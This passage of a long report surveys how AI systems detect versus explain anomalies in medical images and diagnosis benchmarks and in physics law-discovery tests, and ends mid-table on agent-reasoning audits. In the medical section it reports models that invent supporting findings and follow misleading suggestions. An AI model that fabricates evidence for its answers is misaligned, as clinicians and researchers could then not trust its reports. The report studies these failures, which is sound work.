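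Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40.0% of these direct questions correctly on the atypical images, not much more than the share of variants it named without a hint about where to look. The two scores measure slightly different things, but if the model found it easy to see the variants and hard to explain them, it should have scored much higher on the direct questions.

Several obvious remedies did little. Warning the models that an image might show rare anatomy raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points for seven models and lowered it for one other. More reasoning time changed the results on atypical images by no more than 4 points. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 235-billion-parameter model scored 25.9% on atypical images, and the 2-billion-parameter model scored 25.0%. When allowed to answer "unsure", the models did so for only 2.5% of the atypical images on average.

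### Right answers from the wrong evidence

A system can also detect disease correctly using evidence unrelated to the disease. In a well-known 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in the X-rays from one hospital than in those from the others. The networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image. They often did worse on X-rays from a hospital outside the training data.

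Such a shortcut can catch most cases of a disease. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and pneumonia is present in 300 from Hospital A and 10 from Hospital B. A detector that flags every image with Hospital A's marker would catch 300 of the 310 cases, or 97%, without using any information about the lungs, but it would also raise 700 false alarms. It would catch no cases at a third hospital that uses a different marker.

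These detectors gave no explanation, but a doctor who saw a correct alarm would naturally assume that the detector had found something in the lungs. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found a similar problem in systems that detected Covid-19 from X-rays. The systems relied on cues such as text markers and the patient's position.

With vision-language models, the misleading cue can come from the question. Mayer and colleagues told three models that each image probably showed atypical anatomy, suggested the answer that would be correct if it did, and asked them to disagree only if the image gave direct evidence against it. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on atypical images but fell from 80% to 42% on typical ones, where the suggestion was false. GPT-5 was mostly following the suggestion, so the 95% does not show that it had become very good at recognizing rare anatomy.

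The researchers also wrote questions about medical decisions for 70 of the images. One showed an ultrasound from a multiple pregnancy and asked whether a single resuscitation team would be enough for the delivery. GPT-5 chose correctly for 88.6% of the atypical images but only 22.9% of the typical ones. It tended to pick the more cautious option, which was correct for all of the atypical images and none of the typical ones. The models sometimes invented findings that supported the cautious option. A correct decision on these questions was therefore poor evidence that the model had recognized the anatomy. The question set is small and sensitive to wording, so the exact percentages matter less than the large gap between atypical and typical images.

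In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked inside small open-weight models to find out how a sentence can override an image. In one example, a chest X-ray clearly shows pneumonia, but the accompanying text reads "no cough reported" and the model answers that there is no pneumonia. The models had answered correctly without the misleading text.

The researchers recorded the model's internal activity when it answered without the misleading sentence. They then ran it again with the sentence, replacing the activity of one layer at a time with the recorded version to see which layers restored the right answer. This led them to less than 1% of the attention heads, which move information between different parts of the input. Suppressing these heads reduced how often models followed the misleading text by up to 41 percentage points and did little harm to their answers on normal questions.

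This is stronger evidence than a model's own account of its reasoning, because the researchers changed the mechanism and the answer changed too. It suggests that these models could still use the information in the image, but the text outweighed it. The two models in which they traced these heads have only about 4 billion parameters, so much larger models may resolve such conflicts differently. The finding also may not apply to the fused kidneys, where the models may never have extracted the relevant information from the image.

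### Correct findings and a wrong diagnosis

The anatomy questions require almost no diagnosis, because a model that detects the fused kidney only has to report it. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (Jing, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Neural-MedBench, a test that requires much more. It has 200 tasks from 120 neurology cases, with brain scans, patient records and clinical notes. On the complex diseases, GPT-5's first answer was right in 17 of 60 tasks (28%). Senior physicians averaged about 35% and medical students 3%.

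Two neurologists independently categorized a random sample of 100 wrong answers. They agreed well (κ = 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Type of error | What the model did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning failure | Observed the features correctly but inferred the wrong cause | 51% |
| Perceptual failure | Missed or misread something in the image | 27% |
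| Visual hallucination | Reported a finding that was not there | 13% |
| Knowledge gap | Lacked a medical fact needed for the diagnosis | 9% |

In the reasoning failures, models often relied too heavily on one type of MRI image. For example, a model might detect a bright area on one image but fail to use another image that shows whether the damage is recent. Models also confused old damage with new damage, or attributed several separate lesions to a single disease, which resembles people's preference for simple explanations.

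About half of the errors (51%) therefore fit the pattern of a correct observation followed by a wrong explanation. This figure is a share of errors, so it doesn't show how often models explain their correct observations wrongly. That rate also depends on how many cases the models got right.

Suppose Model X diagnoses 20 of 100 cases correctly and Model Y diagnoses 80, and reasoning failures make up 51% of each model's errors. Suppose also that every correct diagnosis rested on correct observations. About 41 of Model X's 80 errors are then reasoning failures, so it observed the findings correctly in 61 cases and explained 20 of them, or 33%. About 10 of Model Y's 20 errors are reasoning failures, so it explained 80 of 90, or 89%. The error analysis would report the same 51% for both models. To calculate how often a model explained the findings it observed correctly, the neurologists would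 also have had to check a sample of the correct answers and record whether the model had identified the findings in each.

The 51% figure has other limitations. Jing and colleagues discarded cases that were easy for baseline models, which changes the mix of errors. The models also received the patient's written history, so some of the findings they reported as observations may have come from a doctor's notes. The neurologists could judge a model's observations only from its written output.

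The two studies suggest that whether models fail at detection or explanation depends on the case. Models often miss an anomaly when it is a strange shape that contradicts what they have learned about anatomy. When the findings are more familiar but several diseases could produce them, models more often detect the findings but choose the wrong disease.

### When one finding changes the diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis may happen because a case looks like a familiar disease, even though one finding points to another disease. The Einstellung effect is psychologists' term for applying a familiar solution to a problem that needs a different one. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models for this effect with 5,383 pairs of written cases covering 49 diseases.

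The researchers had a language model turn each structured patient record into a story told by the patient, which served as the control case. They then identified the findings that distinguish the patient's disease from the closest alternative diagnosis, replaced them with findings typical of that alternative, and left the rest of the story unchanged. This trap case looks much like the control but has a different correct diagnosis. These cases don't test detection, because every patient reports symptoms.

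Their main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of pairs in which the model gave the same diagnosis for the trap as for the control, counting only pairs in which it diagnosed the control correctly. GPT-5's rate was 51.87%, so in about half of these pairs it did not change its diagnosis when the decisive evidence changed.

The trap rate understates the failures, because a model can also avoid the old diagnosis but wrongly name a third disease. The published scores are enough to calculate how often each error happened. GPT-5 diagnosed both cases correctly in 15.78% of all pairs and the control correctly in 54.30%, so when it solved the control, it also solved the trap 29% of the time (15.78 / 54.30). The table gives the same calculation for other systems.

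| System | Control correct | Trap: correct | Trap: same diagnosis as control | Trap: another disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| ECR-Agent (uses Qwen3-32B) | 69% | 35% | 34% | 31% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 solved the same share of traps. Claude had a lower trap rate only because it more often replaced the old diagnosis with another wrong one. Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models have stronger expectations, which make them more likely to miss contrary evidence, but their results don't support this well. GPT-5 had the highest trap rate of any general model except Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-14B, but it also solved more complete pairs than any other model tested outside ECR-Agent.

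Pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and early HIV infection were among the diseases with the highest trap rates. Their symptoms overlap with those of more common conditions such as flu and anxiety. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the decisive finding entirely, even though all the evidence was in a short written story. In the rest, it mentioned the finding but didn't analyse it enough or explained it away.

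The control cases may themselves be hard to diagnose. Chen and colleagues kept only patients for whom the probabilities of the true disease and its main alternative were within half a percentage point of each other in the original data. If those probabilities already take the patient's symptoms into account, the control has no clear answer, and a model could get it right simply by favouring one of the two diseases. The model would then tend to favour the same disease in the trap case, which would raise the trap rate even if the model hadn't missed any evidence. The near-equal probabilities might also explain why the best model correctly diagnosed only 54% of the controls.

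Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1% of them. This is some reassurance, but they were judging whether the intended diagnosis was appropriate, which is easier than diagnosing unaided.

The researchers also built ECR-Agent to reduce the problem. It lists several candidate diseases, looks up findings that would distinguish them, and then predicts what else the patient should have if each disease were present. It lowers a disease's score for every expected finding that is missing. Most models in LUCA failed at a similar step, in which they had to work out what results each possible fault would produce.

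ECR-Agent got both cases right in 24.2% of pairs, compared with 11.9% for the same model without it. But most of the improvement came from diagnosing more of the control cases correctly. Among pairs with a correct control, the share of traps solved rose only from 29% to 35%. ECR-Agent had also practised on separate cases made by the same method, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes. A version without this practice solved 36% of the traps after a correct control, so the practice evidently helped with ordinary diagnosis but not with noticing the changed evidence.

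### Hard cases that AI systems diagnose well

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has done far better than these tests might suggest. A study published in *Science* in October 2026 tested it on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of them correctly, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Both of MAI-DxO's scores are well above the averages of 18% to 34% for the smaller models that Salimi and colleagues tested on interactive diagnosis with little or no built-in reasoning.

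*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the test worked. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and she has not improved with antibiotics. The AI system or physician then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Eventually the system has to commit to one diagnosis.

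Another language model compares that diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. A diagnosis that names the right general type of disease but makes a major error about its cause or location scores only 3, so vague explanations are unlikely to pass. Physicians who checked samples of the scoring disagreed with it on five of 112 diagnoses, and in four of those they thought it was too strict.

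MAI-DxO is a scaffold in which one language model plays five doctors. The first doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after every finding. The second chooses the tests that would best distinguish between these diseases. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, points out evidence that contradicts it and proposes tests that could disprove it. The fourth keeps costs down, and the fifth checks for mistakes.

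A case from the *Science* study shows both the failure and the possible remedy. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient who had been falling repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests for it and finally blamed a combination of factors. The weakness was real, but this explanation was wrong. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums and lost teeth to the patient's earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit. It suggested scurvy, which a vitamin C test confirmed.

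Nerve disease could explain weak legs but not bleeding gums. The arguing doctor is meant to catch this kind of mismatch. The researchers found that GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, sometimes stayed with an early idea for too long, and one case can't show how often the arrangement prevents this. The case was also a simulation based on an old one, so GPT-5's mistake harmed nobody.

The five-doctor arrangement probably explains only part of MAI-DxO's advantage over physicians. In the 2025 tests, Nori and colleagues found that o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% of the cases, at an estimated cost of $7,850 each, while physicians averaged 20%. With the five doctors, o3 reached 79.9% at $2,397 per case or 85.5% at $7,184, depending on how much it could spend on diagnostic tests. For o3, the arrangement mainly saved money. Other models gained more accuracy, and the average improvement was 11 percentage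 points.

### What simulated cases leave out

MAI-DxO's 83% score measures how often it adequately explained an anomaly it was given. Every case involves a patient who was already ill, and a journal published each one because doctors eventually found the cause. MAI-DxO never had to detect that something was wrong, and no case involved a healthy person with one odd test result. The score therefore does not measure missed illness or false alarms. MAI-DxO failed to explain about 52 of the 304 cases adequately, even though it had the information that each patient was ill and could order any test.

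The simulation also removes most of the perceptual work. When the system orders a scan, the gatekeeper answers in words, so someone has already interpreted the image. A model that would miss a fused kidney on a scan would read "horseshoe kidney" in the reply. MAI-DxO's success is therefore compatible with the poor results on medical images, and a hospital that gave such a system raw scans might get much worse diagnoses than one would expect from the 83%.

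When a system requests a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper invents a realistic result, because Nori and colleagues found that the answer "not available" was a clue that the system was on the wrong track. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that revealed the diagnosis. But the gatekeeper has the correct diagnosis, so its invented results may fit the disease more neatly than real ones would. Real tests can be wrong, and real patients forget things or describe them badly.

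Some of the models may have been trained on the published cases. As a partial check, the researchers held back the 56 most recent cases while developing the system. Many of these were published after the models' training data ended.

The comparison with physicians also needs care. The Korean journalist Park Jung-min reports in *의사보다 낫네* (2026) that the physicians scored 22% without reference materials, so access to textbooks and web searches made a large difference. Park also cites TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals usually give cases this difficult to specialists or teams. The 36% is therefore a fair estimate of what one general physician can do with a hard case, but not of what a hospital can do. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study also didn't establish whether patients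 would be better off. Microsoft plans to test the system in a Boston hospital.

Some evidence from real patients' records is favourable. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, published in *Science*. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in several experiments, including one that used the records of emergency department patients. One of these patients had a history of lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. The model correctly suggested that lupus had inflamed the patient's heart.

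That model was o1, which is now old, and the emergency experiment had only 76 cases. Newer models would probably do better. Like the simulated cases, though, these records describe people who already knew that something was wrong, and the model worked from what doctors and nurses had written down. The records came from real care and were presumably less tidy than a published case, so the result is better evidence about hospital diagnosis than a high score on the journal's cases. But the experiment tested the model's diagnoses, not their effect on treatment. That effect depends partly on whether doctors notice the model's mistakes, which other researchers have studied by giving clinicians incorrect AI advice.

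## Physics: unexplained signals and hidden laws

An odd reading in a physics experiment may come from nature or from the instrument, and the data alone may not show which. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, whose detector sat under a mountain at Gran Sasso in Italy, announced that neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva seemed to have arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Neutrinos are particles with very little mass that pass through rock almost undisturbed. Light takes about 2.4 milliseconds to cover the 730 kilometres, so the neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light by about 25 parts in a million. OPERA had timed more than 15,000 of them, far too many for random error to explain the gap.

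The detection was correct, because the recorded times really did depart from what accepted theory predicts. Finding the cause took months.

### Explaining OPERA's early neutrinos

A wrong distance was an unlikely cause, because light travels 18 metres in 60 nanoseconds and surveyors had measured the route to within about 20 centimetres.

The statistical analysis was a more serious possible source of error. CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a target in pulses about 10 microseconds long, and nobody could tell which moment of a pulse had produced a given neutrino. OPERA had to match the pattern of arrivals to the shape of the pulses, and a small mismatch could have looked like an early arrival. So in the autumn CERN sent pulses only about 3 nanoseconds long. OPERA detected 20 neutrinos from these pulses, and they also arrived about 60 nanoseconds early. This ruled out a mismatch but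 not a bad clock, because the new test used the same clock.

Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that if the neutrinos were really faster than light, they would lose much of their energy on the way. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, recorded no sign of this loss. That made a mistake more likely but didn't show where it was.

In February 2012 OPERA reported two faults in its timing equipment. An optical fibre that carried the time signal from GPS satellites to the detector's main clock was not fully plugged in. Less light got through, so the receiving circuit responded about 73 nanoseconds late, the clock ran behind, and every neutrino seemed early. An oscillator in the clock also ran slightly fast, which shifted the times by about 15 nanoseconds in the other direction. Together the faults made the neutrinos seem about 58 nanoseconds early.

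A loose connector with an effect of the right size is still only a good hypothesis. The evidence that distinguished it from other explanations came from cosmic-ray muons, which had nothing to do with CERN. Some of these muons crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector, LVD, which had its own clock. The two teams compared several years of these crossings and found that OPERA's clock had been off by about 73 nanoseconds from 2008 until the end of 2011, the period of the neutrino measurements. ICARUS then timed neutrinos from the short pulses and found that they arrived on time. Four detectors at Gran Sasso got the same result with a new set of pulses in May 2012.

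The final explanation therefore matched the anomaly's size, direction and dates, and a second clock confirmed it. Few tests of AI systems require an explanation to meet all these conditions.

### Unusual collisions and noise bursts

Machine-learning searches at particle colliders detect anomalies automatically but leave physicists to explain them. At the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second. Physicists often search for unusual collisions with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress the description of a collision into a few numbers and then rebuild it. If x is the original list of particle energies and directions and x̂ is the rebuilt version, the anomaly score can be the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖². The network is worse at rebuilding unfamiliar collisions, so a high score indicates that a collision is unlike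 those in the training data, but not what caused the difference.

A flagged collision could reflect a new particle, a rare product of known physics, or a noisy sensor that reported energy no particle had deposited. Physicists use further checks to distinguish these. A new particle should produce an excess of collisions at one mass, known processes should appear about as often as simulations predict, and a bad sensor tends to fire in the same place. In a search published in 2024, the ATLAS collaboration kept the collisions that its autoencoder reconstructed least accurately, looked for an excess at any one mass in nine kinds of particle pair, and found no significant excess.

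Even a good anomaly detector will mostly flag ordinary collisions when new physics is rare. Suppose that 10 collisions in a million contain a new particle, and that the anomaly detector flags half of those and 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 1,005 collisions, of which 5 contain the particle.

Gravitational-wave detectors have a similar problem with glitches, short bursts of noise that can resemble a passing wave. LIGO has two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana. A real wave reaches both within about 10 milliseconds, so a burst in only one is probably noise. Comparing the detectors helps researchers decide whether to discard a burst, but it doesn't identify the cause.

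Gravity Spy, a project that combines volunteers with a neural network, sorts glitches by their shape on a plot of frequency against time. Some class names suggest a cause. "Scattered light" glitches, for instance, occur when stray laser light bounces off a moving surface and rejoins the main beam. Other names, such as "blip", only describe the shape, so the network can classify a blip correctly without explaining it. Researchers have struggled to find what causes most blips.

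In 2017, LIGO staff in Washington State traced one group of glitches to ravens. A microphone had picked up sounds at the same moments as the glitches, but this correlation didn't identify the source. Staff identified the birds only after they found peck marks in the ice on a pipe outside the building and produced similar glitches by imitating the pecking.

### Investigating an anomaly without being told

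A language-model agent could in principle do this kind of follow-up, because it can form a hypothesis and choose an experiment. There is little published evidence on how well agents explain real glitches or collider anomalies, and the nearest tests use simulated worlds. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated world called LongChang, in which the agent has to notice the anomaly itself.

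The agent is in a virtual room with balls and boxes. It can push, throw, hold and release them, and it can design its own apparatus, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. It is told to explore freely and report what it learns, but not that the laws of physics may have been altered. One of the 15 rooms obeys ordinary physics, and each of the others has one altered law. For example, heavier objects fall more slowly in one room, and red balls attract each other in another.

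A judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then checks whether the report identifies the altered law, including the conditions under which it applies, and whether the recorded experiments support every claim. A report counts as a discovery only if it passes both checks. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in altered rooms, and the other 11 models made none. The percentages imply 42 runs per model, so Astra succeeded in 7.

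Astra's claims were supported in 97.6% of runs, but it had the correct law in only 19.0%. Typically it found something true but incomplete. In one room it showed that the red balls it tested attracted each other, but not how the force changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls. Claude Opus 5 named the correct law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. That check may be harsh on long reports, since one unsupported claim is enough to fail. The judge also came from the same company as the only model that did well on the check.

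Some models did not investigate anomalies they had observed. In one room, a hidden force drives the red ball north, and any push or throw switches the force off for ten units of time. Astra was holding the blue ball when the red one began to move by itself. It postponed the test it had planned, measured the delay, checked whether pushing the blue ball also reset the delay, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash recorded a similar restart of the motion but continued with its original plan.

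To test how much a hint would help, the researchers told Astra that the room might have altered laws and gave it a clue about the one in use. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6%, or 12 runs in 42. The increase of five runs could be due to chance, and Astra still failed in the other 30, so noticing the anomaly was probably not its main difficulty. But Yang and colleagues did not count how often each model noticed something odd, so their results don't show how often models correctly explained the anomalies they noticed.

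### Recovering an altered law

In most tests of law discovery, the agent is told what to look for. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters known laws in 12 areas of physics so that a model can't answer from memory. An alteration might replace an addition with a multiplication or change an exponent. For example, if the exponent in Newton's law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², becomes 3, doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The units of G change too, so that both sides of the equation still have units of force.

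The agent chooses inputs, such as the masses and the distance, and the simulator returns the output. In the harder versions, the altered law is one part of a larger system, so the agent can't observe the law directly, although it knows the system's other equations. Each area has 27 tasks (three levels of difficulty for the law, three variants at each level and three levels of system complexity), for a total of 324. The agent still has less to work out than OPERA's physicists did because, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, it already knows which variables matter.

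NewtonBench scores the form of the law separately from its predictions. For symbolic accuracy, a language model judges whether the submitted equation is mathematically equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of constants. The prediction score compares the two equations' outputs on a set of test inputs, 5,000 of them in the version that *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) used:

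RMSLE = √( (1/N) Σᵢ [log(ŷᵢ + 1) − log(yᵢ + 1)]² )

Here yᵢ is the true output, ŷᵢ is the predicted one, and zero is a perfect score.

An equation can score well on prediction and badly on recovering the law, or the reverse. The force that pulls a pendulum back is proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle of the swing. The formula θ − θ³/6 is wrong, but at half a radian (about 29 degrees) it differs from sin θ by only 0.05%. At 3 radians, it gives −1.5 when the right value is 0.14. An agent that chose this formula after testing only small swings would predict those swings very accurately but have the wrong law. An agent with the right formula and a constant twice as large as it should be would get full marks for the law but predict badly.

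The original results cover models from 2025. The table gives symbolic accuracy for four of the 11 models in *NewtonBench*.

| Model | All tasks | Easy law alone | Hard law alone | Hard law in a complex system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 90.3% | 87.5% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 96.5% | 69.4% | 16.7% |
| o4-mini | 47.8% | 88.9% | 52.8% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 16.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

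GPT-5 scored only about 3 points lower when the equation was harder, but another 47 points lower when that equation was placed inside a complex system. Models had similar trouble with the simulated gene networks, where they struggled to work out how one fault would affect the rest of the system. A noise level of just 0.0001 also lowered accuracy by 12% to 16%, which is a bad sign for work with real instruments.

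Letting the agents run code helped weak models but slightly hurt some strong ones. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 53.1% to 48.1%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the decline to models switching too early from exploring the system to fitting an equation, then settling for one that was not quite right.

*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) keeps the laws of physics unchanged and varies how much the agent is told about each problem. In each of its 97 problems, the agent must find an equation that links several inputs to one output. At the first level, the agent reads a full description of the physical setup. Later levels remove the description, then the meanings of the variables, and finally their names, so that mass might become "var_1". The agent may run up to 100 experiments at every level. An answer counts as correct only if it is equivalent to the true equation, and separate measures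 record how well it fits the data.

| Model | Full description | No description of the setup | No variable meanings | No variable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 49% | 36% | 31% |
| o4-mini | 63% | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 21% | 22% | 12% |

An agent given the full description can in theory derive the equation from textbook physics without running any experiments, while an agent with everything hidden has only the data. The first two models solved fewer than half as many problems with everything hidden as with the full description, and they solved problems with ten or more variables only when they had the full description. These scores may also overstate the models' ability, because an agent can submit a hypothesis during the run and learn whether it is equivalent to the true equation, which OPERA's physicists could not do.

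All three models are old, and newer ones would presumably do better, but *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between prediction and understanding has not closed. It tests agents on 26 research problems, including ten in astrophysics and plasma physics, that each start from a puzzling observation. In one, several models of heat and particle flow predict different power outputs for the same fusion reactor, and the agent must find out why. The agent runs experiments in a scientific simulator and submits a mechanism, both in words and as a program that makes predictions.

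GPT-6 Astra scored 47.4% for prediction, close to the 48.8% for mechanisms found by human scientists. Two judge models checked which scientific insights followed from each mechanism, such as why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched. Astra's mechanisms supported 29.4% of these insights, compared with 69.7% for the humans' mechanisms. Claude Fable 5.1 matched Astra on prediction, and its mechanisms supported 42.4% of the insights. Astra's mechanisms also broke basic scientific constraints in 10 of the 26 problems.

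The comparison favours the humans, because Geng and colleagues drew many of the insight questions from the scientists' own findings and gave each agent only four hours per problem. This does not affect the difference between Fable and Astra, which shows that two agents with the same accuracy can differ a lot in how much they explain.

### Searching for a missing axiom

A physicist who has found a law still has to explain why it holds. AI-Noether, the program by Srivastava and colleagues from the earlier algebraic example, addresses this step. Given a set of axioms and a law that doesn't follow from them, it searches for an additional axiom that would make the law derivable.

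Their main example is Kepler's third law, which links the time p that two bodies take to orbit each other to their masses and the distance between them. Suppose a physicist knows the law but not the formula for gravity. If the bodies have masses m₁ and m₂ and lie at distances d₁ and d₂ from their shared centre of mass, then with suitable units for p, the remaining knowledge is:

- Gravity supplies the force that keeps the second body in orbit, so F = m₂d₂/p².
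- The centre of mass is the balance point, so m₁d₁ = m₂d₂.
- Kepler's law says that G(m₁ + m₂)p² = D³, where D = d₁ + d₂.

The balance point gives d₂ = m₁D/(m₁ + m₂). Putting this into the force equation gives F = m₁m₂D/((m₁ + m₂)p²). The denominator equals D³/G by Kepler's law, so F = Gm₁m₂/D², which is Newton's law of gravity.

AI-Noether finds the missing axiom without being told which steps to take. It treats the axioms and the law as equations, and the set of all values that satisfy them together as a geometric shape. It then splits the shape into pieces that can't be divided further, of which there are four here. Three describe useless cases in which at least one body has no mass. The equations that define the fourth include the formula for gravity. The program adds each candidate equation to the known axioms and keeps those from which the law follows, which here leaves only the formula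 for gravity.

Srivastava and colleagues removed one axiom at a time from nine physical theories, and the program recovered it in almost every case. With two or three axioms missing from six of the theories, it succeeded in 37 of 100 cases, and some of those answers merged several missing axioms into one equation. The program can also return an axiom that works algebraically but makes no physical sense. When the researchers removed the rule that frequency times period equals 1, one of the program's candidates had the product equal to −1.

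The method works only when every axiom and law is a polynomial equation, built from sums and products of variables. Kepler's law can be rearranged into this form, but much of physics uses differential equations, which describe how quantities change from moment to moment. Srivastava and colleagues name these as future work.

AI-Noether also assumes that the law it has to explain is true. Given the 2011 measurement of neutrinos travelling faster than light, it would have looked for an axiom to add to the theory, even though the measurement was wrong.

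### Calculating an answer and finding a cause

Current models are very good at working out what follows from a known theory. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. One was to work out how quickly axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, would turn into light inside a solid. A world expert in the right field could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. The specialists initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they checked, they found the errors were in their own solutions.

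The one problem Astra missed, which no other model solved either, requires working backward from a curve to a differential equation that would produce it. The specialists' equation contains fractional derivatives (an unusual extension of ordinary ones) and a term that depends on the curve's value one unit of time earlier. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed both but did not find the right numbers.

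This is only one problem, and it is slightly unfair because the prompt doesn't indicate that such exotic terms are allowed, so it is weak evidence that Astra is bad at reasoning from effects to causes. But the other 49 answers aren't evidence that Astra is good at this, because those problems specify the physics and require only a consequence. A curve can have many possible causes, so explaining one is unlike doing a well-posed calculation, which has one answer. Chandra and colleagues note that other equations with similar coefficients also fit their curve, and they would have accepted any that fit it well.

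In the OPERA case, calculating the error was much easier than finding its cause. Anyone who knew that the fibre delayed the clock by 73 nanoseconds and that the oscillator offset 15 of those could calculate the error by subtraction. But the collaboration took about five months after its announcement to discover a problem with the fibre. Chandra and colleagues similarly argue that theoretical physicists have to build a theory, choose a good question and turn it into a calculation before they have anything to solve. They also report that, in their experience, agents are poor at switching to a more tractable problem when the original proves too hard, though they have not measured this.

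Skill at calculation should still help an agent explain an anomaly, because the agent has to work out what a suspected cause would produce. But it would first have to think of a possible cause, such as the loose fibre.

### Wrong physical explanations on record

Few documented cases from 2025 or 2026 show an AI system giving a wrong physical explanation of a real, measured effect. The small number of cases is weak evidence of how often such errors happen, because a physicist who gets a bad explanation from a chatbot will usually discard it without publishing it, and the true cause of a new effect may stay unknown for a long time.

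The clearest examples come from simulations, where the researchers know the true cause. In LongChang's room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports because they either claimed a law that wasn't there or explained ordinary behaviour without enough evidence. The judge rejected none of GPT-6 Astra's three reports.

In one of the rejected reports, DeepSeek-Flash correctly observed that a ball pushed equally hard on two surfaces rolled further on a grey tile. It concluded that the tile had less friction, but the tile was only decoration. The ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could have caused the difference in distance. Starting the ball from rest each time would have ruled this out.

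## Research agents at work: audits of their reasoning and disputed findings

Starting the ball from rest would have taken the DeepSeek agent one more experiment. Skipping a test like that is more serious in real research, where no judge has the right answer and a reader may see only the final report. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tried to measure how often agents skip such tests. They recorded more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas of science and examined the reasoning in a sample.

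In four of the areas, including running molecular simulations and operating an atomic force microscope, the agent mostly has to follow a well-known procedure. A fifth, planning how to make a molecule, requires searching through many possible routes. In the other three, the agent must infer the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the layout of a resistor network from measurements between pairs of points, or which ions are dissolved in a solution.

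The ion task is the most like diagnosis. The agent can add reagents, heat the solution, measure its acidity or hold a sample in a flame, and a simulator calculates what it would see. The easiest version has three to five possible ions, which behave quite differently. The hardest has at least 15, and some, such as silver and mercury, react similarly. The sample is limited, so the agent has to choose tests that separate the remaining candidates. The agent is told at the start that the solution contains unknown ions, so it never has to detect anything.

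The models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B (an open-weight model from OpenAI) and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three are old as of December 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60% on the hardest ion and spectra tasks.

### Labelling each step of an investigation

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate the records, or traces, in two passes. In the first, it labelled what the agent was doing at each step: stating a hypothesis, running a test, gathering evidence, making a judgment, updating a belief or committing to an answer. In the second, it linked related steps, such as a test and the hypothesis it tested, or a result and the hypothesis it contradicted. Every label and link had to include a quotation from the trace, and a program checked that the quotation appeared there.

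The researchers could then search the diagrams for patterns. Suppose an agent writes that a solution may contain silver and adds chloride, which should turn silver into a white solid. No solid forms, but the agent submits silver as its answer anyway. The diagram would contain a hypothesis, a test and a contradicting result, but no update. If the agent had never added the chloride, the diagram would contain a hypothesis with no test.

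| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
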